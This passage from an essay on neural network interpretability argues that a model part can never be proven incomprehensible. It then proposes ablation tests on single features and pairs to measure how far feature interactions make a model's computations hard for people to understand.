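The failures are no more representative. Until somebody thought of rotations, the 512 neurons in Nanda's network would have been a convincing example of structure that people cannot group. A researcher can prove that a computation has a simple description by finding one, but a long, unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that none exists, and no general method can establish that a description is the shortest possible. It may therefore be impossible to confirm that some part of a model will never make sense to people.

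Researchers could still measure how many parts people have to consider together at present. They would choose behaviours at random, switch off features one at a time and in pairs, and use the results to predict the effect of switching off larger sets. If removing feature A lowers the model's score for an answer by 2, removing B lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5, a person can study A and B separately. If removing both lowers it by 9, A and B interact and have to be studied together. If the predictions were usually right for sets of five or ten, most of the model's complexity would come from how many parts it has. If the predictions usually failed, many steps would be like the example with 12 features, and people would need to find an idea such as "odd" or "even" for each step.

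The test would have to use the original model, because the fixed attention layers in an attribution graph may hide some of the interactions researchers are looking for. The number of feature sets to test also grows quickly with the size of the sets. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs but more than two million sets of five, so researchers could test every pair but only a sample of the larger sets.
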